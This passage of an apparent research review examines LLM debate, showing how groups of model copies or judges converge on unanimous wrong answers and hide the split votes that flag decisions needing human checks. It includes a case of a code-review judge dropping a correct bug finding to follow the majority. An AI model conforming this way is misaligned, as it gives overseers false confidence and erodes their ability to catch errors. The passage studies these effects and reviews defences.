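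The judges changed between 10.4% and 11.8% of their verdicts in each of the four conditions. Real peers therefore had little effect on how many verdicts judges changed, but more effect on which ones. Showing judges the peers' reasoning as well as their verdicts raised unanimity by 4.3 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 8.1. The excerpts of reasoning also made the prompt longer, so persuasion may not explain all of this small increase.

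For the random-verdict control, Shu invented peers who called a program correct 82% of the time, regardless of its quality. If agreement depended on useful information from peers, it should have risen very little. Agreement rose a lot, but less than it did with no peers at all, so the invented verdicts probably did not cause most of the increase.

Shu also reports that 89.5% of the changes in this control followed the majority of the random verdicts, and concludes that labels steer judges. The design makes this hard to establish because, with six verdicts drawn at those odds, the majority is "correct" about 99% of the time when there is no tie. The result therefore mostly shows that nine in ten changes were from "incorrect" to "correct". Most of the programs did work, so the judges might have made many of the same changes when revising alone.

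Self-revision can either increase or reduce agreement among copies of a model. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the average share of copies that gave their group's most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, self-revision raised this share from 58.4% to 73.0% on the maths problems but lowered it from 87.2% to 81.7% on the MMLU questions. Debate raised it on both, to 83.5% and 90.1% respectively.

Views can also converge without discussion when there is no right answer. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) gave 25 copies of a model different personas and opinions on contested topics. Over ten rounds, copies that saw only their own earlier text lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. In 98 of 108 runs, the copies ended with less variance when they discussed the topic as a group than when they were alone. In 53 runs, every copy that still held a position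 was on the same side, so the groups were not simply compromising.

### The loss of disagreement as a warning sign

A person or another program can use disagreement among judges to choose which decisions to check. Before Shu's debate, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and 16 of those votes were split. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all of those votes were unanimous. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

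For these 291 programs, a split vote was only a weak sign that the majority was wrong. The majority was wrong in 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. About 60% of all the votes were split, so one would expect most of the errors to occur in split votes anyway.

Across all 600 programs, the majority was right in 65.3% of votes that split 4 to 3 and in 85.5% of the rest. A debate that turns close votes into unanimous ones therefore hides some of the decisions that most need checking.

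Shu also replaced one judge's verdict with a vote from outside the panel, which was the pass or fail result of running the program on a fifth of its tests. Shu did this for each of the seven judges in turn, giving 2,037 substitutions across the 291 programs. Replacing one vote can reverse a majority only if the vote is 4 to 3.

Before the debate, replacing one judge's vote with the outside vote changed the result in eight cases, all for the better. These eight came from two programs, where replacing any of the four judges in the majority reversed the decision. After each round of debate, the outside vote changed no results, even though two votes were still 4 to 3 after the first round.

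The loss in accuracy was tiny. The outside vote added an average of 0.39 points before the debate, while the debate added about 0.7. But an outside check takes few resources to run early, and Shu sensibly recommends using it before the judges reconsider, even alone.

### Unreadable responses

Shu's 291 programs were easier than the full set. In the first round of debate, 277 of the 600 programs dropped out because at least one judge's response had no readable verdict. Of those, 31.1% had originally split the judges 4 to 3, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. Shu followed the same programs throughout, because comparing all 600 before the debate with only the remaining ones afterwards would have exaggerated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points.

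One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu excluded this judge, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%, but this check covered only 298 programs. The effect of debate on most of the closely contested programs is still unknown.

Unreadable answers can also make debate look more harmful than it is. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited responses to 350 tokens, Ministral-3-8B scored 26.3 points lower on the MMLU questions after debate than after self-revision. By the last round of debate, 82.2% of its answers were unreadable. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points.

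### What depends on the wording of the control

The controls used by Hao and colleagues and by Shu show that many changes after a discussion would also happen without one. The share depends on how the researcher asks for the second answer. On GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues told it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. It could see its first answer in both cases, which may be why it changed its answers less often than they varied between fresh prompts.

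In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found a similar difference in six small open models. The models lost 10.3% of their right answers after one sentence asking them to double-check and 19.7% after six lines of neutral reminders, such as a request to review the question carefully.

Hao and colleagues used the same instruction with and without peers, so their comparison is fair for that instruction. In the control, Shu explicitly asked for a careful second look, which could have prompted more changes than the debate prompt without peers. If so, the 79.6% figure overstates how much agreement would have formed without peers. A plain request to answer again might have given a much lower figure.

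Removing the peers also removes the answers they stated, so a no-peer control cannot separate the influence of other speakers from the influence of repeated text. To separate the two, Hu and Qu added six lines that stated the same wrong answer and varied who appeared to say it. They used the wrong option that each model had rated most likely.

| Text before the second answer | Right answers lost |
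| --- | --- |
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

A repeated wrong answer was highly persuasive even when it wasn't attributed to anyone. Attributing it to anonymous speakers made it less persuasive, while attributing it to experts made it more so. Stating the answer without a speaker produced most of the rise from 10.3% in the no-peer control to 79.4% with experts. If the no-peer control had been the only comparison, the whole rise would have looked like the effect of the experts.

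*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) describes a design that separates these effects while keeping the final instruction the same. After its first answer, the model answers again with no added text, with other answers shown as plain text, or with those same answers presented as the views of six named people. Because repetition could also matter, another version repeats the text six times without naming anyone.

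How a model comes to change its answer can also differ with and without peers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), when Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading peers' responses, its new answer was already settled before it wrote any reasoning in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer alone.

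## How discussion turns an early majority into a unanimous error

A vote improves on a single answer only if the voters make partly different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a two-option question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). If they always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

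Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If three models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are all wrong only 2.7% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If the models always agree, a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time.

Most groups fall between these extremes. If *r* is the correlation between the models' errors, then:

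effective voters = 3/(1 + 2*r*)

This is the number of independent voters whose average vote would vary as much as the average of the three real voters. Each model's accuracy is 70% throughout the table. In the middle row, the models share one answer half the time and answer independently otherwise.

| Error correlation | Effective voters | Vote is right | All three are wrong | Unanimous answers that are right |
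| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 78.4% | 2.7% | 92.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 74.2% | 16.4% | 76.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

Discussion brings answers closer together, which raises the correlation between them. The vote generally becomes more accurate only if discussion also makes the individual answers more accurate.

### Why discussion need not make answers more accurate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that discussion alone does not make a language model more likely to be right. Their mathematical model represents each participant's belief as a count for each possible answer. A participant gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. It then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

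Suppose a participant has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It reads five answers from participants with the same belief. On average, three of these are right and two are wrong, so the counts become 9 and 6 and the participant is still right 60% of the time. In a single debate, five right answers would raise its belief in the right answer to 73% (11 of 15), and five wrong ones would lower it to 40%. Over many debates, the rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

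The proof assumes that the participants whose answers a model reads believe in the right answer, on average, as strongly as the model does, which is reasonable for copies of one model. The proof also assumes that the model counts answers without judging them, so a sound argument for the right answer has no more effect than a poor argument for a wrong one. This second assumption is harder to accept, because Hao and colleagues found that copies of GPT-4o adopted an available right answer somewhat more often than they gave one up for a peer's wrong answer.

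Even where the argument holds, it applies only to individual answers. Participants who read the same set of answers start to give more similar answers themselves, so a vote after the discussion can be less accurate than a vote before it.

In experiments with five copies of a model and seven tests, debate did worse on average than a vote on the copies' first answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with the vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate's lower average for Qwen came entirely from the two maths tests. On simple arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with the vote and 76% after two rounds of debate. On four of the five tests outside maths, it scored slightly higher with debate than with the vote.

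Some of the arithmetic loss may be due to the limit on response length. The protocol allowed 512 tokens, and Batra and colleagues found that this limit cut off 28% to 50% of a newer Qwen model's responses before the final answer.

Choi and colleagues also tried making the updates favour the majority. When a copy kept any answer that matched the previous majority, Qwen's two-round average rose to 76.3%, still just below the plain vote. Keeping every right answer once it appeared raised the five-round average from 70.8% to 82.9%. That method requires an answer key, though, and preserves lucky guesses, as does the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised in self-critique tests.

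### The same groups with and without discussion

The experiments in *Debate or Vote* compare debate with a single round of answers, so they cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of repeated revision. Batra and colleagues ran discussion and repeated revision for the same number of rounds. They used 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgement, and how to respond to requests that are or seem unsafe. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, though on moral and safety questions it may be an annotator's judgement or a prescribed behaviour.

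Three copies of a model first answered separately. In each of three more rounds, every copy read its own latest response and those of the other two, then answered again. In the control, which the researchers call reflection, the copies received the same message without the others' responses.

The table covers questions that had a reference answer, fixed options, and readable first and final answers from every copy. The differences come from unrounded figures.

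| Model | Accuracy of the vote, before and after debate | Wrong unanimity, reflection | Wrong unanimity, debate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.0% → 89.2% | 6.6% | 9.8% | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% → 77.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | Not given | Not given | +3.6 points |

Debate raised accuracy about a percentage point above the first vote for Qwen and Gemma, while Llama's smaller gain may be due to chance. Only Llama was clearly more accurate after debate than after reflection, because its accuracy fell when it revised alone. Llama's small average gain from debate combines a rise from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions with a fall from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions. On the knowledge questions, wrong unanimity was 22.9% after debate and 11.0% after reflection.

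Groups can become more accurate overall and also agree unanimously on wrong answers more often. When the third copy joins two that share a wrong answer, the majority answer is still wrong, but no copy disagrees with it any more. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimous on that same answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% and 43%, respectively, after reflection.

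Groups that first split two to one and later became unanimous usually settled on the first majority's answer. This happened in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. If each copy had picked one of the group's three current answers at random in every round, the group would have ended on that answer two thirds of the time. The real groups did so somewhat more often, although the interval for Llama starts at 67%, about the same as the random rate.

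For Qwen and Gemma, this match was about equally common in groups that ended right and groups that ended wrong. For Llama, it was more common in groups that ended wrong (80%, against 64%). So unanimous errors more often came from two copies being wrong at the start and the third joining them than from a correct majority changing its answer.

### Twelve rounds of debate

Batra and colleagues then ran twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Among groups whose first answers had differed, 94% to 99% were unanimous after debate, compared with 35% to 37% after reflection. After the first round of debate, 90% of Qwen's groups, 88% of Gemma's and 70% of Llama's never changed an answer again.

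On questions with a reference answer where the copies first disagreed, the three debating copies were equivalent to 1.51 to 1.87 effective voters after one round, but only 1.02 to 1.07 by the end. With reflection, they were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. By the formula, the errors had a correlation of about 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for reflection.

A group can have few effective voters and still be accurate. If debate made a group unanimous on every question, it would count as one effective voter whether it was right on 50% of them or 95%. Wrong unanimity measures harm more directly. After twelve rounds, Qwen's groups were unanimously wrong on 40.0% of these disputed questions with debate and 20.9% with reflection. The rates were 56.8% with debate and 9.1% with reflection for the second model, and 40.3% and 18.9% for the third. There were only about 45 such groups, so the sizes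 of these gaps are uncertain.

### When a copy settles on its new answer

Batra and colleagues tested when a copy settles on a new answer by cutting off its response at various points and making it answer immediately. In a debate, Qwen had usually settled on its new answer before writing any reasoning, but it seldom had when it revised alone. The other two models also settled this early more often in debate. Before any reasoning, the forced answer matched the eventual one in 48.5% of Gemma's changes during debate and 12.6% of those it made alone. For Llama, the figures were 52.4% and 35.4%.

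Some difference is to be expected, because a copy in a debate has usually just read the new answer, whereas a copy revising alone has to come up with it. A copy that settles early can still be influenced by its peers' arguments. In a test on Qwen, reading the peers' reasoning shifted its preference about twice as much as reading only their stated answers. But a copy that settles early often writes its own reasoning after it has decided, so three copies that each argue for the same answer have not necessarily checked it three times.

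The researchers also replaced Qwen's own reasoning with other text. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection about as wide as before, at 47 points. Reasoning about an unrelated question reduced it to 4.6 points, as the debate rate fell from 65.4% to 52.6% and the reflection rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. Batra and colleagues take this to mean that unrelated reasoning disrupts the effect of debate, but that explains only the fall in the debate rate. It is not obvious why reasoning about another question should help a copy reach its later answer sooner.

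### Text that a model takes to be its own

The labelled source of a response affects whether a model chooses its answer, as does the content. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels in the prompt, so that a disagreeing peer's response was presented as the copy's own previous response, and vice versa. This multiplied the odds of choosing the answer that was actually the peer's by about 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Changing a response's position in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most.

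Kumaran and colleagues found a similar preference when the visible answer was a single choice, but Ni found little sign of it when the visible answer was fully worked. The responses in the label-swapping test contained reasoning, so ownership can matter for worked answers too.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a stronger effect in agents based on members of a real citizens' panel that had debated whether to resume a construction project. When an argument for the other side appeared as an agent's own previous turn, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides. In five of the six models, agents followed an argument least when it came from a fellow participant.

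A copy with a correct minority answer therefore has some protection against being swayed, as long as it can see that the answer is its own. But in a group of three, it also reads two responses that disagree with it. Descriptions of the peers can add to their influence. In all three models that Batra and colleagues tested, a peer's stated track record mattered more than whether it was described as a professor, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

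### How often discussion reverses a wrong majority

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured how agents responded to right and wrong majorities while solving logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. The agents worked in groups of three or four, usually made up of different models. Each agent first assigned a role to every character. The group then discussed the characters one at a time, and each agent could change the role it had assigned.

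Agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended it with the right role more than 97% of the time. For agents that began in a wrong majority, the rate ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 34.4% for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the gap between correct and wrong majorities must come from difficulty, since majorities are more likely to be wrong about harder characters.

Even so, the share of four-character puzzles for which the groups got every role correct rose from 17.3% to 69.3%, and for eight characters it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Wu and colleagues credit the debate, but none of their six comparisons had agents work through the characters on their own. These puzzles are easy to check, like the satisfiability puzzles on which Stav and colleagues found that self-critique worked well, so revision alone might have produced much of the gain. A supervising model, such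 as GPT-5, also settled any role on which the agents reached no majority.

For *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each among three copies of one of 14 models. In 253 debates, a right majority became a wrong one, and 149 of these reversals began in the first round of discussion. Keeping the first majority's answer every time would have prevented 251 of the 253 reversals, but it would also have lost 804 corrections. By these figures, debate raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points over the first majority's answer.

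Individual models differed widely from the average. The DeepSeek model lost none of its right majorities, while one Qwen model lost 47.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B changed their answers about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its right majorities and Sonnet only 2.1%.

An 8-point gain is much larger than the gain of about one point that Batra and colleagues found, and the scoring may explain some of the difference. When three copies gave three different answers, Li and colleagues chose the first in alphabetical order, which makes the first vote little better than a guess. In a subset they checked, this rule decided about 10% of the first and final votes. Unreadable answers can also exaggerate the benefit of debate. Batra and colleagues report that these were most common in the first round, and that including groups with unreadable answers would have raised their gain to about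 three points.

Li and colleagues ran a follow-up in which debate and private revision started from the same first answers, and private revision ended with fewer right answers than debate. Hao and colleagues found no such difference in the votes of GPT-4o copies on questions from the same collection, so the result may depend on the model. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong in every model tested.

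These results are compatible with the rise in wrong unanimity, because debate can correct more majorities than it makes wrong and still remove the dissent in most cases where the group ends up wrong.

### Larger groups and a thinking model

Adding voters does not solve the problem if their errors stay correlated. A group of *N* voters whose errors have correlation *r* has *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) effective voters. This number approaches 1/*r* as the group grows, so with a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand voters count as no more than two independent ones.

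Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of up to 30 agents. (Ringelmann was an engineer who found that people pull less hard, on average, in larger groups.) The paper's main measure is the effective number of different answers in a group, calculated from how evenly the answers are spread, regardless of whether they are right.

They had expected that a model that reasons at length before answering might resist its peers better, so they tested five copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on 724 hard MMLU questions. In the table, an agreement score of 1 means all copies gave the same answer.

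| Model | Accuracy alone | Agreement before revision | Agreement after self-revision | Agreement after debate | Effective answers after debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no thinking | 55.6% | 0.96 | 0.879 | 0.911 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 87.2% | 0.91 | 0.920 | 0.983 | 1.02 |

The thinking copies agreed less than the others at first but more after debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that stronger reasoning increases conformity. The result does not establish this, because a model that is usually right will mostly agree on right answers, and an agreement score does not separate these from wrong ones. The two models also differ in ways other than thinking. The result does show that a live group's answers can converge even when the models think, although reasoning first had made models more resistant to scripted wrong majorities.

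More varied answers do not guarantee a more accurate vote. On maths problems with large numbers, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave about 6.1 effective answers after self-revision and 1.8 after debate, but the votes were almost equally accurate, at 28.2% and 26.4%. Much of the extra variety consisted of different wrong numbers.

The study also provides evidence on whether models count answers without judging them. In debates among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, copies with a wrong answer adopted a correct majority's answer 89% of the time on the MMLU questions and 79% on the maths problems. Copies with a right answer gave in to a wrong majority 60% of the time on MMLU and 24% on maths. Correct majorities were therefore more persuasive, especially in maths, though this may be partly because they form on easier questions.

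### Groups in which some members have read something false

An early majority can also be wrong because its members have read the same false information. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one, two or all three members of a group a passage that pointed to a wrong answer. The prompt did not warn them that the passage might be false. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge.

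For comparison, the researchers also took a vote among three separate answers, with the same number of misinformed agents. Without misinformation, debate and voting were about equally accurate. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better, and it was 7 to 12 points worse on moral judgements. Debate gives the misinformed agent a chance to change the other two agents' answers, whereas in a vote they outvote it.

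When agents without the passage disagreed with the misinformed agent, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted a dissenting answer from another uninformed agent. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with more of its peers, 50% to 93% compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents.

Uninformed agents also conformed more when the misinformed agent spoke last. Those that disagreed with it switched to its answer 24% to 62% of the time, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Under one of the two decision rules, the last speaker's answer became the group's answer, so a misinformed agent that spoke last could decide the result alone.

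When two or three agents were misinformed, debate was often more accurate than voting without debate. For GLM and GPT-OSS, the gain was up to 24 points when the group voted after the debate and up to 29 points when the last speaker decided. Debate improved Llama's moral judgements, but it improved Llama's answers to factual questions only when all three agents had read the false passage. On common-sense questions, debate lowered Llama's accuracy by about 7 points.

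These gains don't establish that discussion can correct a misinformed majority, because reconsidering the false passage could explain them equally well. Agents in a debate answered several times, while those in the vote answered once, and no condition had misinformed agents revise alone. The gains also appeared when all three agents had read the same false passage, which left no agent free of the misinformation. Even with the gains, these groups scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read the passage.

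The debates used only passages that GLM and GPT-OSS, two of the three models tested, had both judged misleading, and these were more harmful than the average false passage. Correct information could also spread. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the corresponding loss.

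### Two conflicting results for revision alone

In Shu's panel of seven judges of computer code, revision alone produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round test, only about 36% of the groups that initially disagreed became unanimous after revising alone.

The two studies conflict less when they are compared on the same groups. Shu's judges were unanimous on 83.6% of programs after revising alone, but they had already been unanimous on 43.2%. If revision did not break up any of that earlier agreement, the judges became unanimous on about 71% of the programs on which they had first disagreed. When Batra and colleagues included the questions on which the copies had agreed from the start, Qwen's unanimity after reflection was also 83.6%. Among groups that first disagreed, the rates still differ, at 71% in Shu's study and 36% in Batra's, and several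 differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Shu | Batra and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group | Seven different models | Three copies of one model |
| Questions | Whether a program is correct | Knowledge, moral judgement and safety |
| Instruction in the control | Take a careful second look | The debate message without peers' responses |
| Rounds of revision | One | Twelve |
| Excluded | Programs with any unreadable verdict | Groups with unreadable answers at that step |

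The number of rounds cannot be the reason, because the groups with more rounds agreed less. Group size cannot be the reason either, because seven judges should find it harder to be unanimous than three.

The type of question probably matters a lot. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a judge that rechecks its work can find a mistake and return to the verdict that most of the others gave. Rechecking a verdict on a moral dilemma may reveal no mistake to correct. For Qwen, unanimity on moral trade-offs was 37 points higher after debate than after reflection. The difference was 34 points on public policy, but only 20 on questions that required academic reasoning.

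Why the models disagree may also matter. One of Shu's seven models could be wrong about a program that the other six handled easily. Copies of one model disagree when that model is inconsistent, and Batra and colleagues used settings that kept the output fairly random. When Llama revised alone, only 14% of its groups stopped changing answers after the first round, compared with 70% in debate. Some of the independence that remained after reflection may therefore have been copies continually switching answers without settling on one.

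Shu's instruction to look carefully may also have prompted more corrections than a message with the peers' responses removed would have. Hao and colleagues had found that GPT-4o changed nearly twice the share of its answers when asked to reconsider as when asked to answer again. Finally, the programs Shu had to exclude were more often closely contested, so the judges might have agreed less on the full set.

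*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) produced both patterns with a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study recreated 100 human groups that had discussed the Wason task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent was a copy of the model and started with the answer one participant had given before the discussion.

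| Mode | Unanimous, peers' messages hidden | Unanimous, peers' messages visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 31% | 87% |
| Reasoning | 91% | 100% |

In chat mode, most groups needed discussion to agree. In reasoning mode, they mostly agreed without it, probably because the copies worked out the puzzle for themselves. In the main experiment, 17% of final answers in reasoning mode matched the starting answer the copy had received, compared with 35% in chat mode. Revision alone may therefore produce more agreement when the models can solve the problem, or at least all solve it in the same way.

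Solving the Wason task in the same way does not always help a group. In the familiar version, 84% of the reasoning groups agreed on the right cards. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99% of the groups were unanimous, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The test with hidden messages used only the familiar version, so it is unclear how much of the agreement on wrong answers came from discussion and how much from copies making the same mistake separately.

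## Methods for keeping or recovering a correct minority answer

Prompts that tell a model to trust its own judgement make it reject right answers as well as wrong ones. One such prompt, which Hao and colleagues gave to copies of GPT-4o, suppressed helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Several methods from 2026 change which answers a model reads or how the group's answer is handled afterwards. Most of these methods must first learn from questions with known answers.

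### Overturning a majority after the debate

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions from six tests, then debate each one for two rounds. The debate ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of them, about a quarter.

Minority Sentinel is a small classifier, built from decision trees, that estimates how likely the dissenter is to be right. It uses 22 features of the debate. Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the dissenter kept its position and how often the others endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes. The other eight are GPT-4o's assessments of the reasoning on each side, made without access to the correct answer. If the probability is above a threshold, the dissenter's answer replaces the majority's. The threshold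 ranged from 60% on GSM8K to 94% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to.

The table compares the classifier with two other ways of deciding when to overturn a majority. In the middle row, GPT-4o read the whole debate and gave a ruling.

| Rule | Overturned, dissenter right (of 175) | Overturned, dissenter wrong (of 511) | Precision | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 points |
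| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |

When either the majority or the dissenter is right, overturning the majority gains or loses one correct answer, so a rule raises accuracy only if more than half of its overturns are correct (a precision above 50%). GPT-4o had some ability to tell right dissenters from wrong ones, since it overturned the majority for 40% of the right dissenters and only 18% of the wrong ones. But there were almost three times as many wrong dissenters, so it overturned more right majorities than wrong ones. Minority Sentinel accepted fewer of the right dissenters' answers (22%) but overturned very few right majorities.

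GPT-4o's loss may be smaller than the table shows. He et al. count every ruling for a wrong dissenter as a loss, but on questions with more than two options, the majority can be wrong too, in which case the ruling doesn't replace a correct answer.

The classifier's gain is also uncertain. He et al. report a gain on all six tests, but they chose each test's threshold using the same predictions they then scored. Because a very high threshold overturns almost no majorities, choosing the best threshold for each test makes a loss unlikely. With a single threshold for all six tests, the gain was at most 1.1 points. More than a third of the full gain came from GSM8K, where the classifier overturned 11 majorities and was right every time.

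Minority Sentinel does not change how models respond to one another, and it can't help once the last dissenter has given in. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, nearly all the groups that disagreed at first ended up unanimous. The groups in the study by He and colleagues probably kept more dissent because they debated for only two rounds, used different models and included one that was told to resist conformity.

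He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's poor rulings to blind spots it shares with the debaters. The way the debate is presented to a judge may also matter. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each model's reasoning into steps and merge similar steps to form a tree. At each fork, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks a branch. In one word problem about pizza, it rejected a branch that had added a person called Kate to the number of guests.

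On GSM8K, this auditor kept 97.3% of correct majority answers and recovered 65.4% of correct minority answers. A judge that read the full reasoning kept 89.6% and recovered only 6.7%. After a standard debate, replacing the vote with the auditor raised accuracy from 83.5% to 87.4%. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.1%. Like Minority Sentinel, the auditor can recover a correct answer only if some member of the group has given it.

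### Choosing which answers each copy reads

*Group Perspective Matters* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes DEAR, a system that intervenes during the debate. Three copies of a model with different personas first answer a question and summarise their conclusions. A separate program then measures how similar each pair of responses is in both conclusion and reasoning.

A small neural network uses these similarity scores to select which other copies' responses each copy reads in the next round. A second network sets how random each copy's output is. Wu and colleagues trained both networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the group's final answer was right. They did not alter the language model.

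For Qwen3-8B, the table gives the share of right minority answers that changed to a wrong majority's answer in the next round (harmful conformity) and the share of wrong minority answers that changed to a right majority's answer (beneficial conformity). TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions.

| Test | Harmful conformity, ordinary debate → DEAR | Beneficial conformity, ordinary debate → DEAR | Accuracy, ordinary debate → DEAR |
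| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% |

DEAR lowered harmful conformity and raised beneficial conformity on all four tests. None of the quick prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested achieved this. On GSM8K, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 0.56 to 2.15, so DEAR did more than make the copies less likely to change their answers. A rival method that filters responses by the copies' stated confidence showed the usual trade-off on MATH-500, where it cut harmful conformity to 23.3% but also reduced beneficial conformity to 59.6%.

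The large changes on GSM8K raised accuracy by only two questions out of 400. Correct minorities must rarely have faced wrong majorities on a test this easy, so the fall from 43.3% to 12.5% is probably based on very few cases. The results on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA are more persuasive because accuracy also rose substantially.

It is unclear where DEAR gets the information it needs to be selective. Hussain and Nielbo argue that a method can escape the trade-off only with evidence from outside the exchange of answers. Similarity scores don't provide such evidence, because two copies that share a mistake can look as similar as two that are both right.

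One possible source is the extra reasoning that copies do when they can't see their peers' responses. In a physics example from Wu and colleagues, the copies had to work out how many loops a particle diagram contained, given a factor of 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. Two copies answered six and one answered three. DEAR hid the others' responses from the correct copy, which worked out the exponent again and kept its answer. The other two read its response. One found its mistake in the next round, and the other corrected itself a round later.

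Perhaps the network has learned to isolate a copy that disagrees with the others. That would protect a correct minority, and an incorrect one might find its own mistake when it tries again. That correction would count as beneficial conformity even if the copy never read the majority's answer, because the measure only compares answers before and after. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which no copy read any other's answer, and it was less accurate than the full system. Reading peers' answers therefore seems to improve accuracy, but they do not report either conformity rate for that version.

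DEAR transfers fairly well to other tests. The networks tested on MATH-500 were trained only on GSM8K, and those tested on TruthfulQA were trained only on ARC-Challenge. Wu and colleagues also tried a harder transfer with GPT-4o mini, applying networks trained on maths to other kinds of questions and the reverse.

| Test | Ordinary debate | DEAR trained on the other kind of question | DEAR trained on the same kind |
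| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 72.0% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| GPQA | 40.0% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| GSM-Hard | 54.8% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

The transferred networks kept about a third of the accuracy gain on TruthfulQA and three quarters on MATH-500. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether both kinds of conformity still improved.

The training needs little labelled data. Wu and colleagues used 200 GSM-Hard questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and accuracy on 100 other GSM-Hard questions rose from 65% with ordinary debate to 76% with DEAR.

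### Passing doubtful answers to a person

A group can also decline to answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use the probabilities that models state during a debate to decide whether to act on the group's answer or pass the question to a person. Their groups consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and the main test used ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro.

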